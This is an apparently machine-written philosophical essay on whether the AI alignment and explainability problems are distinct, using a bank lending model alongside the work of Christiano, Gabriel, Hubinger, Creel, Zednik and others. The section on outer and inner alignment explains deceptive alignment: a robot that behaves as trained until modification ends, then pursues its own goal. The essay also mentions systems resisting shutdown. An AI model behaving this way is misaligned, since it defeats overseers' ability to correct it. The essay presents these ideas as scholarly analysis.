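# Are the Alignment Problem and the Explainability Problem in AI Distinct?

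## The two problems and four senses in which they could be distinct

The AI alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or society intend or value. The explainability problem is the problem of giving people a true and understandable account of why an AI system behaved as it did. Both arise because engineers now train most AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and training can produce a system with aims nobody chose and workings nobody can follow. The problems are easy to treat as one because they share this origin and because looking inside a system is one way to find out what it aims at. Whether they are distinct depends a good deal on what "distinct" means.

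### How training works

A bank that wants to automate its lending could write the rules itself, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed half their income. If a rule turned out badly, somebody at the bank could explain its purpose. Alternatively, the bank could train a model, which is a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Here the input is what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, and the output is p, the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay).

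To set the weights, engineers need an objective, a quantity that training pushes up or down. A common one for this job uses past loans with known outcomes. If p is the estimated probability of default, the penalty is −ln p when the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) when the borrower repaid. For a borrower who defaulted, an estimate of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3, and an estimate of 0.8 gets about 0.22. The training program averages the penalty over all the past loans, works out which small change to each weight would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats, often many thousands of times. Nobody specifies how much a missed payment should matter, because training sets the weights by lowering the average penalty.

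The cost formula captures only part of what the bank may want. Suppose the bank wants to make sound loans without discriminating by race. The formula measures only how well p matches repayment, and only among people to whom the bank has already lent, since it never learned whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The objective is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Deleting race from the inputs does not close the gap between the two, because other data, such as income, collateral and neighbourhood, may carry information correlated with race or ethnicity (*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, 2026). A model can also do better on its objective while doing worse on something its makers cared about. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites work by Fuster and colleagues, who found that machine-learned credit scores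 were more accurate on average than traditional ones but showed wider racial disparities.

The weights also come without labels. When there are only a dozen of them, an analyst can still read them one at a time. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, numbers pass through many layers of simple units, and the effect of any one weight depends on a great many others. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares the process to growing a plant: developers set the conditions that shape growth, and the structure that results is hard to predict or explain. (Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that grow them.)

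Chatbots are built on language models, which are first trained on a different objective, predicting the next word of a text. Developers then adjust them further, often by rewarding answers that human raters approve of, and approval is also a proxy. Many of these models now write out reasoning, called chain of thought, while working towards an answer. This text reads like an explanation, but it is one only if the steps it describes helped produce the answer.

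### Two questions about one loan

The alignment question about the bank's finished system is whether it lends as the bank intends. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) defines the alignment problem as the challenge of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want them to do. The word "try" separates misalignment from incompetence. A rudimentary chess program that loses to mediocre players is still trying to win, so Dung counts it as weak rather than misaligned. Likewise, a loan model that misjudges farmers because the bank has lent to very few of them is inaccurate rather than misaligned. A model that marks people down for living in a largely Black neighbourhood is misaligned if the bank did not want it to do so.

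Even a scoring formula can have a goal in Dung's deliberately thin sense, which requires only that attributing the goal to the system helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Dung concedes that goals are harder to identify in systems that learn from labelled examples, like the loan model, and ties their goals to the task they are trained on. Alignment researchers also distinguish outer alignment, which is whether the training objective matches what people want, from inner alignment, which is whether the trained system's own goal matches that objective. The loan model's problems are mostly with outer alignment.

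The applicant instead wants to know why the bank refused the application, and US law requires the bank to answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the notice that a lender must send after a refusal, listing the "principal reasons". It argues that the law requires these reasons to be faithful, meaning that they must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision and not just be plausible.

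The law requires little of an explanation beyond truth. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rule, requires lenders to name the factors they actually scored, even if a factor's link to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant", as with the age of the applicant's car. Lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant; "length of residence" is enough. An applicant can therefore receive a true explanation and still not know whether the factor is sensible or fair to use, so answering the explainability question can leave the alignment question open.

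Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, thinks this sort of answer gives consumers too little and wants banks to supply a justification as well. It would set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms in an argument the applicant can follow and contest. Górski points out that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired during a ruling, and that the reasons a judge gives in public are separate from the psychology behind them. That seems right about judges. But a justification says why a decision was good, which is already partly the alignment question. It also can't replace a faithful explanation, because a bank could write an excellent justification for a decision its model reached on other grounds.

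### Explanations for whom, of what, and how

People in the field use "explainability" and "interpretability" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates them by audience. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, especially users and those affected by a decision, and is usually nontechnical. Interpretability is explanation for theorists, meaning scientists and AI researchers who want to know what a system is doing, and is often quite technical. Chalmers divides interpretability into behavioural interpretability, which works from inputs and outputs, as when an analyst changes one entry on a loan application and watches the score, and mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal mechanisms. The explainability problem in the broad sense covers all of this, since it is the problem of giving a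 true account that somebody can understand, whether that person is an applicant or an engineer.

A process is opaque to a person who does not know the parts of it that matter for judging its result. A bank's short scoring formula may be clear to its statistician but opaque to an applicant, either because the applicant cannot read the mathematics or because the bank keeps the formula secret. As Górski recounts, European courts have let companies withhold source code and exact parameters as trade secrets, so a simple model can be as opaque to an outsider as a huge one.

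Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global one covers how the system treats applicants in general. The most important factor can differ between the two. In Górski's example, a model gives income half the weight overall, but credit history decides the outcome for one particular applicant, who would learn little from the overall weights. Courts have not agreed on which kind of explanation people can demand. An Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the overall weights are enough, but an Advocate General advising the EU's Court of Justice in a credit-scoring case wanted both kinds.

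Finally, engineers can build a system so that people can understand it, or add an explanation afterwards. The standard example of the former is logistic regression, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of default, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b measures how much that fact moves the log-odds. Anyone with a little training can see how the model works from the equation alone. Górski and many others reserve the word "interpretable" for models like this one, but Chalmers uses it differently.

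A neural network has no such page to read, so engineers attach an explainer. Some explainers assign each input a share of the result ("age 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection"). Others, such as the popular method LIME, fit a simple model to the complicated one and explain the simple one instead. Counterfactual explainers report what change in the input would have reversed the decision. All of these can mislead. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that the recipient of an added explanation has to trust it blindly, but also that built-in interpretability cannot reveal everything about a model and does not by itself achieve the goals people usually want it for.

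Even when an explainer makes no errors, someone has to choose what it reports. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a credit applicant with four marks against them. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5. A widely used method divides joint effects evenly, so it assigns 2 to each of the first pair, and a letter with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would cut the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that entry was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" leaves choices open, and that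 these have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. Part of the explainability problem is therefore about what people want explanations for, and better tools will not remove it.

### Four senses of "distinct"

The two problems are logically independent if people could solve either one and leave the other unsolved. Supporting this claim takes a clear case in each direction. A one-page points table that deducts forty points for living in certain neighbourhoods is as explainable as a lending system can be, but it is misaligned if the bank using it wants to avoid discrimination. In the reverse case, a neural network lends exactly as the bank intends, although nobody can explain it. An opponent would have to show that one of these descriptions is incoherent, for instance by arguing that people already intend the system to act on reasons they can follow. On Dung's account, however, solving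 the alignment problem means figuring out how to build aligned systems. A network that turned out well by luck shows that a single system can be aligned without being explainable, but it leaves open whether anyone could reliably produce such networks without understanding them.

The two problems are evidentially independent if someone could know that a system is aligned without being able to explain it. Behavioural tests that settled whether a system is aligned would support this independence. Such tests exist for lending, though they require care. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* warns that two models can show the same gap in approvals between groups while concentrating their worst errors on different groups, so an auditor who looks only at approvals and refusals will miss the difference. But the auditor can also look at the probabilities, and neither check requires an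 explanation of any score. The same paper notes that a model's predictions may be explainable while its fairness, which is a property of many decisions together, remains opaque.

Cases where behaviour is weak evidence of alignment count against evidential independence. Amodei argues that because developers do not understand their models' internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict misaligned behaviour and struggle to rule it out. He compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. This worry is much stronger for a capable language model, which might be deceptively aligned (behaving as intended in training while having a different goal that it would pursue later), than for a loan formula that always returns the same score for the same form. So evidential independence could hold for some kinds of system but not others.

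Practical independence means that work on one problem neither helps nor harms work on the other. A controlled experiment could refute it by giving an explanation tool to some engineers, withholding it from equally skilled colleagues, and comparing how many misaligned systems each group repairs. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a developer can use the explanation of a wrong prediction to find an input on which the model should not rely, and then remove the dependence. Explanation work can also do harm. Shanklin and colleagues add that an unfaithful explanation can misdirect the repair, and Leblanc notes that insisting on an interpretable model can make training harder. A bank that insists on one anyway may end up judging borrowers less well. Supporting practical independence would require a series of comparisons that found no effect either way, and a sceptic could still attribute those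 results to inadequate tools.

In the institutional sense, the two problems are distinct if different people, methods or rules handle them. American credit law offers evidence on both sides. In April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the CFPB finalised a rule under which it stops using disparate impact, the statistical analysis of lending outcomes for unintended bias. Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit. The CFPB could drop the check on outcomes and keep the check on reasons, which suggests separate rules, but both came under the same statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the same agency. The separation looks weaker among AI researchers. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) lists interpretability alongside outer and inner alignment as one of the field's key research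 agendas, and treats explainability as part of interpretability.

The two problems can be distinct in one of these senses but not in another, as the loan system shows. Suppose the bank's neural network lends as intended, with race playing no part, but nobody can explain any of its scores. That supports logical independence in one direction. Whether the bank could know that the network lends as intended depends on what it intended. If it had intended only a certain pattern of results, such as equal error rates across groups, auditors could check with a spreadsheet. But it intended that race play no part in producing the scores, and two models with identical error rates can differ on that. The auditors could vary the neighbourhood on test applications and see how the scores change, but that is behavioural interpretability in Chalmers's sense, so they would already be partly explaining the system.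 For this intention, evidential independence fails, even though the same case supports logical independence.

The remaining senses can also differ, because the two problems can be institutionally separate without being practically independent. The staff who write refusal letters and the staff who check for discrimination may work in different departments, under different rules, and hardly ever meet. But if a batch of letters lists "neighbourhood" as a principal reason and someone forwards them, the second department may find a fault that its statistics had missed.

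## How philosophers frame the alignment problem

Authors define the alignment problem in similar-sounding ways but disagree about what has to match people's wishes. Some say it is what the system does, while others say it is what the system is trying to do, or how it goes about it. Anyone who can observe a system's results can compare them with what people wanted without explaining the system's behavior. But a statement about what the system is trying to do is already part of such an explanation.

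### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that before starting a machine that learns, people should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...", a passage later authors often quote. He had in mind a checkers program that reviewed its past games, adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. He compared such machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. The owner of a bottle factory run by a program for maximum productivity might go bankrupt, with a stock of unsalable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

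People who quote that sentence tend to shorten the condition at its start. Wiener was writing about machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with, because the machines act so fast that nobody has the data to step in. Shortly before, he had complained that automation deprives the designer of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He compared the designer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

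So an operator who understood the machine in time could stop it even if its purpose were wrong. Wiener's idea of a correct purpose doesn't include explanation, but he worries about getting the purpose right beforehand because operators come to understand the machine too late to stop it.

### Control, and what a system is trying to do

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this worry to machines more capable than people and called it the control problem. Dung describes it as the problem of making powerful AI systems behave in ways that are good by their designers' values, and recounts two of Bostrom's theses about why this may be hard. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, so a highly intelligent system may not have sensible goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that staying in operation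 and gaining resources help with most goals, so a system with a harmless-sounding goal could still have reason to resist being switched off. Neither thesis depends on the system being opaque, so engineers who could read every step of its planning would face the same problem, though they would know about it in advance.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to giving a machine a fixed objective. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recounts Russell's example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. In Russell's alternative, as *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) summarises it, the system should treat people's values as uncertain. The formal versions, called assistance games, describe a person and a system making a decision together when the system has incomplete information about the person's preferences.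 Such a system needs a good account of the person, but the description doesn't require the person to understand the system.

Controlling an AI system is different from aligning it. Dung points out that a powerful enough person can force someone else to do what he wants, but this does not make the other person share his goals. Likewise, an AI system could behave well only because its makers control it. Christiano (2018) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, where he describes putting an AI in a very secure box as a way of coping with its bad preferences, and alignment as avoiding bad preferences altogether.

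Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a system A as aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term "intent alignment". Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. His definition covers an assistant's motives but not its knowledge or ability.

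Suppose a second assistant also comes home with apples, because the shop pays it a commission on them. The bags are identical, and only the first assistant is aligned. To tell which one is, H needs an explanation of why each assistant bought apples. But the first assistant was aligned before H asked. Christiano's definition therefore presupposes that "why did it do that?" has a true answer, though it does not require anybody to know it. This is compatible with logical independence but makes evidential independence much harder to defend.

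Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, partly because nobody is sure how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system's motive is whatever its training rewarded, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not generally aim at it. So H cannot infer the motive from the training set-up either.

Dung's definition is close to Christiano's, with designers in place of the operator, but it relies on the thin notion of a goal that he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A goal in this sense is an objective pattern in behaviour, and typically the system seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them when something disturbs them. Nobody has to find the goal written down among the weights. Still, because attributing the goal has to help people make sense of the system, the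 definition already contains a modest kind of explanation. It is behavioural, in Chalmers's sense, and it covers situations that have not yet come up. A system that behaves well only inside its box fits a different pattern from an aligned one, even if the difference would show only after someone opened the box. (Whether behaviour ever settles which goal a system has is a harder matter, and one on which there are proofs.)

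### Aligned with what?

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divides the alignment problem into the technical question of how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative question of which values to encode. Dung uses "the alignment problem" only for the technical question, reasoning that people can choose the values once engineers can build systems that do what their designers want.

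Gabriel calls a view of this sort the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Much of the AI he has in mind learns by maximising a numerical reward over time. That suits utilitarianism, which also requires maximising something. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which are supposed to hold even when violating them would increase the total being maximised. The way a system is built may therefore limit which values it can be given.

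On the normative side, Gabriel considers six things a system could be aligned with, and moves on from each because of a difficulty with it.

| Target | The agent does... | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I instruct it to do | It may be too literal. An agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. |
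| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour reveals I prefer | People choose things that harm them, and people with few opportunities may learn to want less. |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to hurt someone. |
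| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest, but I am not entitled to steal. |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Somebody has to choose the values, and it is unclear who has the right. |

These definitions all begin "the agent does", and none specifies how the agent decides what to do or whether anyone can follow the process. Most of the difficulties concern what people want or ought to want, and a complete explanation of the machine would not remove them. Some of the targets do require a good deal of understanding, but on the machine's part. Gabriel thinks that to grasp what people intend, a system might need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meanings.

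On Gabriel's account, whether alignment requires explanation depends partly on which values people choose. He observes that Kantian and contractualist moral theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test its reasons in certain ways. If a society adopts values of that kind, and holds that people affected by a decision are owed the reasons for it, a system that cannot give those reasons is not fully aligned. If the society adopts utilitarianism instead, the same system might be.

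### Outer alignment, inner alignment and deception

The six targets do not specify where in a system's development things go wrong. The usual vocabulary for describing this comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

They start with the goal that the programmers have in mind. The programmers write down a formula to stand for it, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective; for the bank, this was the penalty on bad estimates of default. Training then searches for weights that score well on the formula. Usually, perhaps, it finds a network that has picked up a collection of useful habits. But it could find a network that runs a search of its own, going through possible plans and choosing those that rate highly on some objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its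 internal objective the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

In these terms, outer alignment closes the gap between the programmers' goal and the base objective, and inner alignment closes the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Write B for the base objective, M for the mesa-objective, θ for the weights, and π for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. If the network is good at pursuing its own objective, training amounts to this:

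θ* = the θ that maximises E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = the π that maximises E[M(π | θ)].

E stands for expected value. In the first expression, training selects the weights whose policy does best on B. In the second, the network selects the policy that does best on M. M affects the first expression only through the policy it produces, so two networks that pursue different objectives but act alike in training get the same score, and that score gives no basis for selecting one over the other.

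Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will therefore both score perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the door-seeking agent goes to the door, while the red-seeking agent goes just as competently to the red objects.

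Checking outer alignment does not require anyone to look inside the trained network. An auditor can compare the bank's formula with its intentions before training begins and see that the formula contains nothing about race. Inner alignment is different, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not by its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle but is not optimizing for anything. The network's internal workings also entirely determine its mesa-objective. Under this definition, the claim that a system is inner aligned belongs in a mechanistic explanation of it.

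LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, reports a looser usage, on which inner alignment concerns a mismatch between a well-specified objective and the system's resulting behaviour. If the red-seeking agent only ever runs in mazes where all the doors are red and nothing else is, Hubinger and colleagues would still call its objective misaligned, but on the behavioural usage there is no mismatch. The stricter usage also assumes that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for having one.

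Deceptive alignment is a failure of inner alignment in which the system behaves well for a strategic reason. The 2019 paper gives the example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The robot will run five times, and its makers can modify it only after each of the first two runs, which are its training. If it goes to B during training, they change its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, they leave it unchanged, and it can go to B in the remaining three runs. A robot that knows all this will therefore go to A until training ends. Waiting is the better strategy whenever more than one run follows training, and a commercial system might run millions of times.

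Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, have some understanding of the objective that training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. They presented the phenomenon as hypothetical in 2019, and the grid illustrates an incentive without showing that real systems respond to it.

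The definition of deceptive alignment depends on explanation more heavily than any other in this literature. A robot with goal A and a robot with goal B behave the same way during training, but for different reasons, and "deceptively aligned" describes the reason. Hubinger and colleagues considered selecting networks by their internal workings instead of their scores, but judged this out of reach, mainly because methods for seeing inside networks were too limited.

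### Results, means and reasons

Philosophers who start from ethics instead of machine learning have reached a similar division. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, argues that describing a system as "aligned" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies the alignment's aim, scope and constituency.

The aim is the kind of standard an AI system should meet, such as safety, morality, law or the user's intentions. Baum imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into every household robot. The Jones family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, but it doesn't return because, under the theory, it should dig wells for people who need its help more. The robot is morally aligned but useless to the Joneses. The constituency is the person or group whose standard counts. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has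 tended to concentrate on a single operator, but Baum's constituency can also be a whole society.

The scope of alignment bears most directly on explanation. In one example, Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant. Adam gets the booking, and so achieves what Baum calls outcome alignment. But if Adam got it by bribing the staff or threatening the shift manager, it has failed at execution alignment, at least by society's standards, even if Peter approved of the threats.

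Peter can check the outcome by reading his email. Checking the execution takes more evidence, and how much more depends on what "execution" includes. Adam's bribes and threats are actions, so a complete record of its messages would reveal them. But Baum also says that ethical alignment concerns "how and why" a system acts, and that the field of machine ethics tries to ensure that agents act for the right reasons. Even a complete record of messages might not reveal those reasons. An assistant that refrains from bribery because bribery is wrong may leave the same record as one that refrains because it has no money.

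This fits a little awkwardly with Baum's formal definition, under which a system is more aligned when a larger share of its behaviour meets the chosen standard. One can measure that share without explaining the behaviour. Baum avoids this difficulty by including the underlying decision-making process in the behaviour, but then nobody can measure the share without knowing what the process was. The bank that wanted race to play no part in its scores was asking for execution alignment in this demanding sense. Baum also links the two problems in a footnote, which points out that if a system learns a user's values, someone has to work out how to show the user what it has learned. This connects alignment to what people want from explainable AI.

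### Disagreement about the word

Because so many definitions are in use, the same system can be aligned for one author and misaligned for another. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts uses of the term into three ideals. Under "task reliability", a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Dung's weak chess program is misaligned by this standard, although he counts it as aligned because it is trying to win. Under "social judiciousness", alignment depends on whether a deployed system creates or worsens bad trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the world, regardless of what it has done so far.

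Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict in practice. Training a model to make fewer factual errors improves its task reliability, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes a possibly misaligned system more capable. The ideals also require explanations of different things. Task reliability concerns measurable behaviour, and social judiciousness concerns a system together with its surroundings. Only takeover avoidance concerns what the system itself is optimizing for, which is a fact about its internals.

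Other critics find the phrase "value alignment" close to empty. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The share using preferences was likely to be large because all 94 papers came from a search for work citing four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The 79% is also uncertain, since pairs of readers agreed on whether a paper defined values only about 75% of the time, with a chance-corrected score of 0.22 (1 would be perfect agreement). Even so, the error would have to be very large for the field to have a settled definition. LaCroix, who also finds the standard statement of the problem vague, has since offered a structural definition in *Relative Principals,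 Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that counts gaps in information between people and systems among the sources of misalignment.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) shows the problem with the crudest way of defining alignment by results instead of motives, which is to call a system aligned if it causes no harm. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Intentions also can't be observed directly, so unless somebody specifies them in advance, people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did severe harm, judging the system by results would mean calling it misaligned in retrospect, although it did just what its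 users wanted. Großmann would rather judge a system against a target specified beforehand. This avoids the hindsight problem, but explanation is still needed if the target is that the system should be trying to do what its user wants.

In practice, much of the field has settled for defining alignment by behaviour. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals, values and behaviours. But scientists largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so researchers work on behaviour and use the narrower definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". By this definition, the robot on the grid counts as aligned throughout its training and becomes misaligned on its third run, although its objective has not changed.

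## How philosophers frame the explainability problem

Philosophers disagree about what is missing when nobody can explain an AI system. Some philosophers of science think it is knowledge, because a person has the system's result without knowing the steps behind it. Another concern is understanding, since a scientist can predict a disease with a neural network without learning anything about the disease. Political philosophers care more about what institutions owe the people they make decisions about. An explanation that addresses one of these concerns can be useless for another, and several philosophers argue that often nobody needs an explanation.

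### Opacity as missing knowledge

The definition that Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls the earliest and most cited was not written with today's AI in mind. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was discussing scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. In substance, he defines two terms:

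- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every such element.

A single unknown element makes a system opaque, so opacity is common. It is also relative to a person and a time, so a system that an applicant cannot understand today may be clear to the same applicant next year. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes the "impossible" in the stronger definition to depend on practical limits such as time, money and computing power, which better tools could extend. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, replies that some opacity does not arise from the observer's limitations.

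Much depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys gives the example of a proof in which one mathematician needs a certain step to justify the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, but its owner would have no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Someone who had memorised every weight in a neural network would have much the same problem.

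In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that Humphreys is wrong to emphasise speed. All modern computers calculate too fast for people to follow, but people can read the logs afterwards. Slowing down a long program doesn't help much, because checking it line by line could take longer than a lifetime, and a reader who finished might still not understand how the steps work together.

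Creel instead divides transparency according to what a person knows. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models often lack it because programmers keep adding local patches that make the model run but have no theoretical rationale, so a simple description of the algorithm may no longer be true. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard cosmology packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers aboard balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could detect this by reading the code.

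None of these guarantees another. For example, an engineer can trace an image through every unit of a small network and still be unable to state the rule the network uses to classify it.

One of Creel's cases shows why the kind of transparency matters. Courts use risk scores to predict reoffending, and some of these scores count previous arrests. Where police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the score carries that disparity into sentencing. A defendant couldn't discover this from the algorithm or the code, and would need to know how the data were produced and how the software uses them. If the court wants sentences that don't depend on race, the system is misaligned. Someone could understand the whole program and miss this, so a modest explanation of the data would help more than a complete explanation of the software.

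### Who is asking

Zednik starts from Humphreys's definition and tries to work out which elements are relevant to whom. He counts an element as relevant to a person if that person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. He borrows a set of questions from David Marr, whose account of explanation is influential in cognitive science, and applies them to a loan-risk system much like the bank's.

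| Question | What answers it | Who mostly needs the answer | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | The outputs it gives for various inputs | The teller entering the data | Dates of birth go in as YYYYMMDD, and a score of 0.794 comes out |
| Why does it do that? | The pattern in the world that its behaviour tracks | Loan officers, applicants, regulators | 0.794 means high risk, perhaps because the applicant was born abroad |
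| How does it do it? | The steps or categories between input and output | Software engineers | It may combine data into a category resembling "foolhardy" |
| Where does it do it? | The physical parts that do the work | Hardware engineers, sometimes regulators | The country in which a server processes the data |

Zednik thinks that answering "how" and "where" questions about a system means looking inside it, as everyday talk of black boxes suggests, but that applicants and regulators mostly need to look at the environment in which the system learned and now operates. For example, knowing that a low income counted against the application is much more useful to an applicant than knowing about one of the system's internal categories.

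His best-known example, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, is a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It labelled the photographs correctly, so a description of *what* it did would not have revealed the problem, but an explanation of *why* would have mentioned the clouds. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, would probably have shown that the network was responding to them.

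The tank network has the same fault as the maze agent that followed red things instead of doors. A good answer to Zednik's "why" question, unlike an answer to his "what" question, includes whether the system is responding to the feature its makers intended. For a classifier, that is a large part of the alignment question.

Large language models are opaque to nearly everybody. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind a model's output in real time, and doubts that they could always do so afterwards. He compares this with air crashes, where investigators work backwards from the flight recorder and the wreckage. Language models have no equivalent of the recorder, so an organisation may find that a model's output contributed to a disaster without learning what inside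 the model produced it.

### What institutions owe people

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a teacher evaluation system it used in deciding whom to fire. The model behind it was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain the decisions. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without learning the charge. She thinks both suffered an injustice as well as a lack of information.

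Vredenburgh treats a right as a constraint on what decision-makers may do. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that the alternatives protect that interest less well, and that the burdens are tolerable to everyone. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected afterwards. People need these abilities most in hierarchical institutions they cannot reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. Officials there have power over them and often know little about their circumstances.

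To decide which kind of explanation would protect this interest, Vredenburgh distinguishes the reasons that moved a decision-maker, the causes of an outcome, and the reasons that count in favour of a decision. She argues that institutions owe people the last two, stated in terms of the relevant rules. The causal explanation covers what generally leads to the outcome the rules reward, such as the circumstances in which people repay loans, and need not trace how a particular model reached a particular decision. She argues that institutions usually don't owe people the decision-maker's actual motives, partly because courts and agencies can often detect discrimination better from statistical patterns than from a single case.

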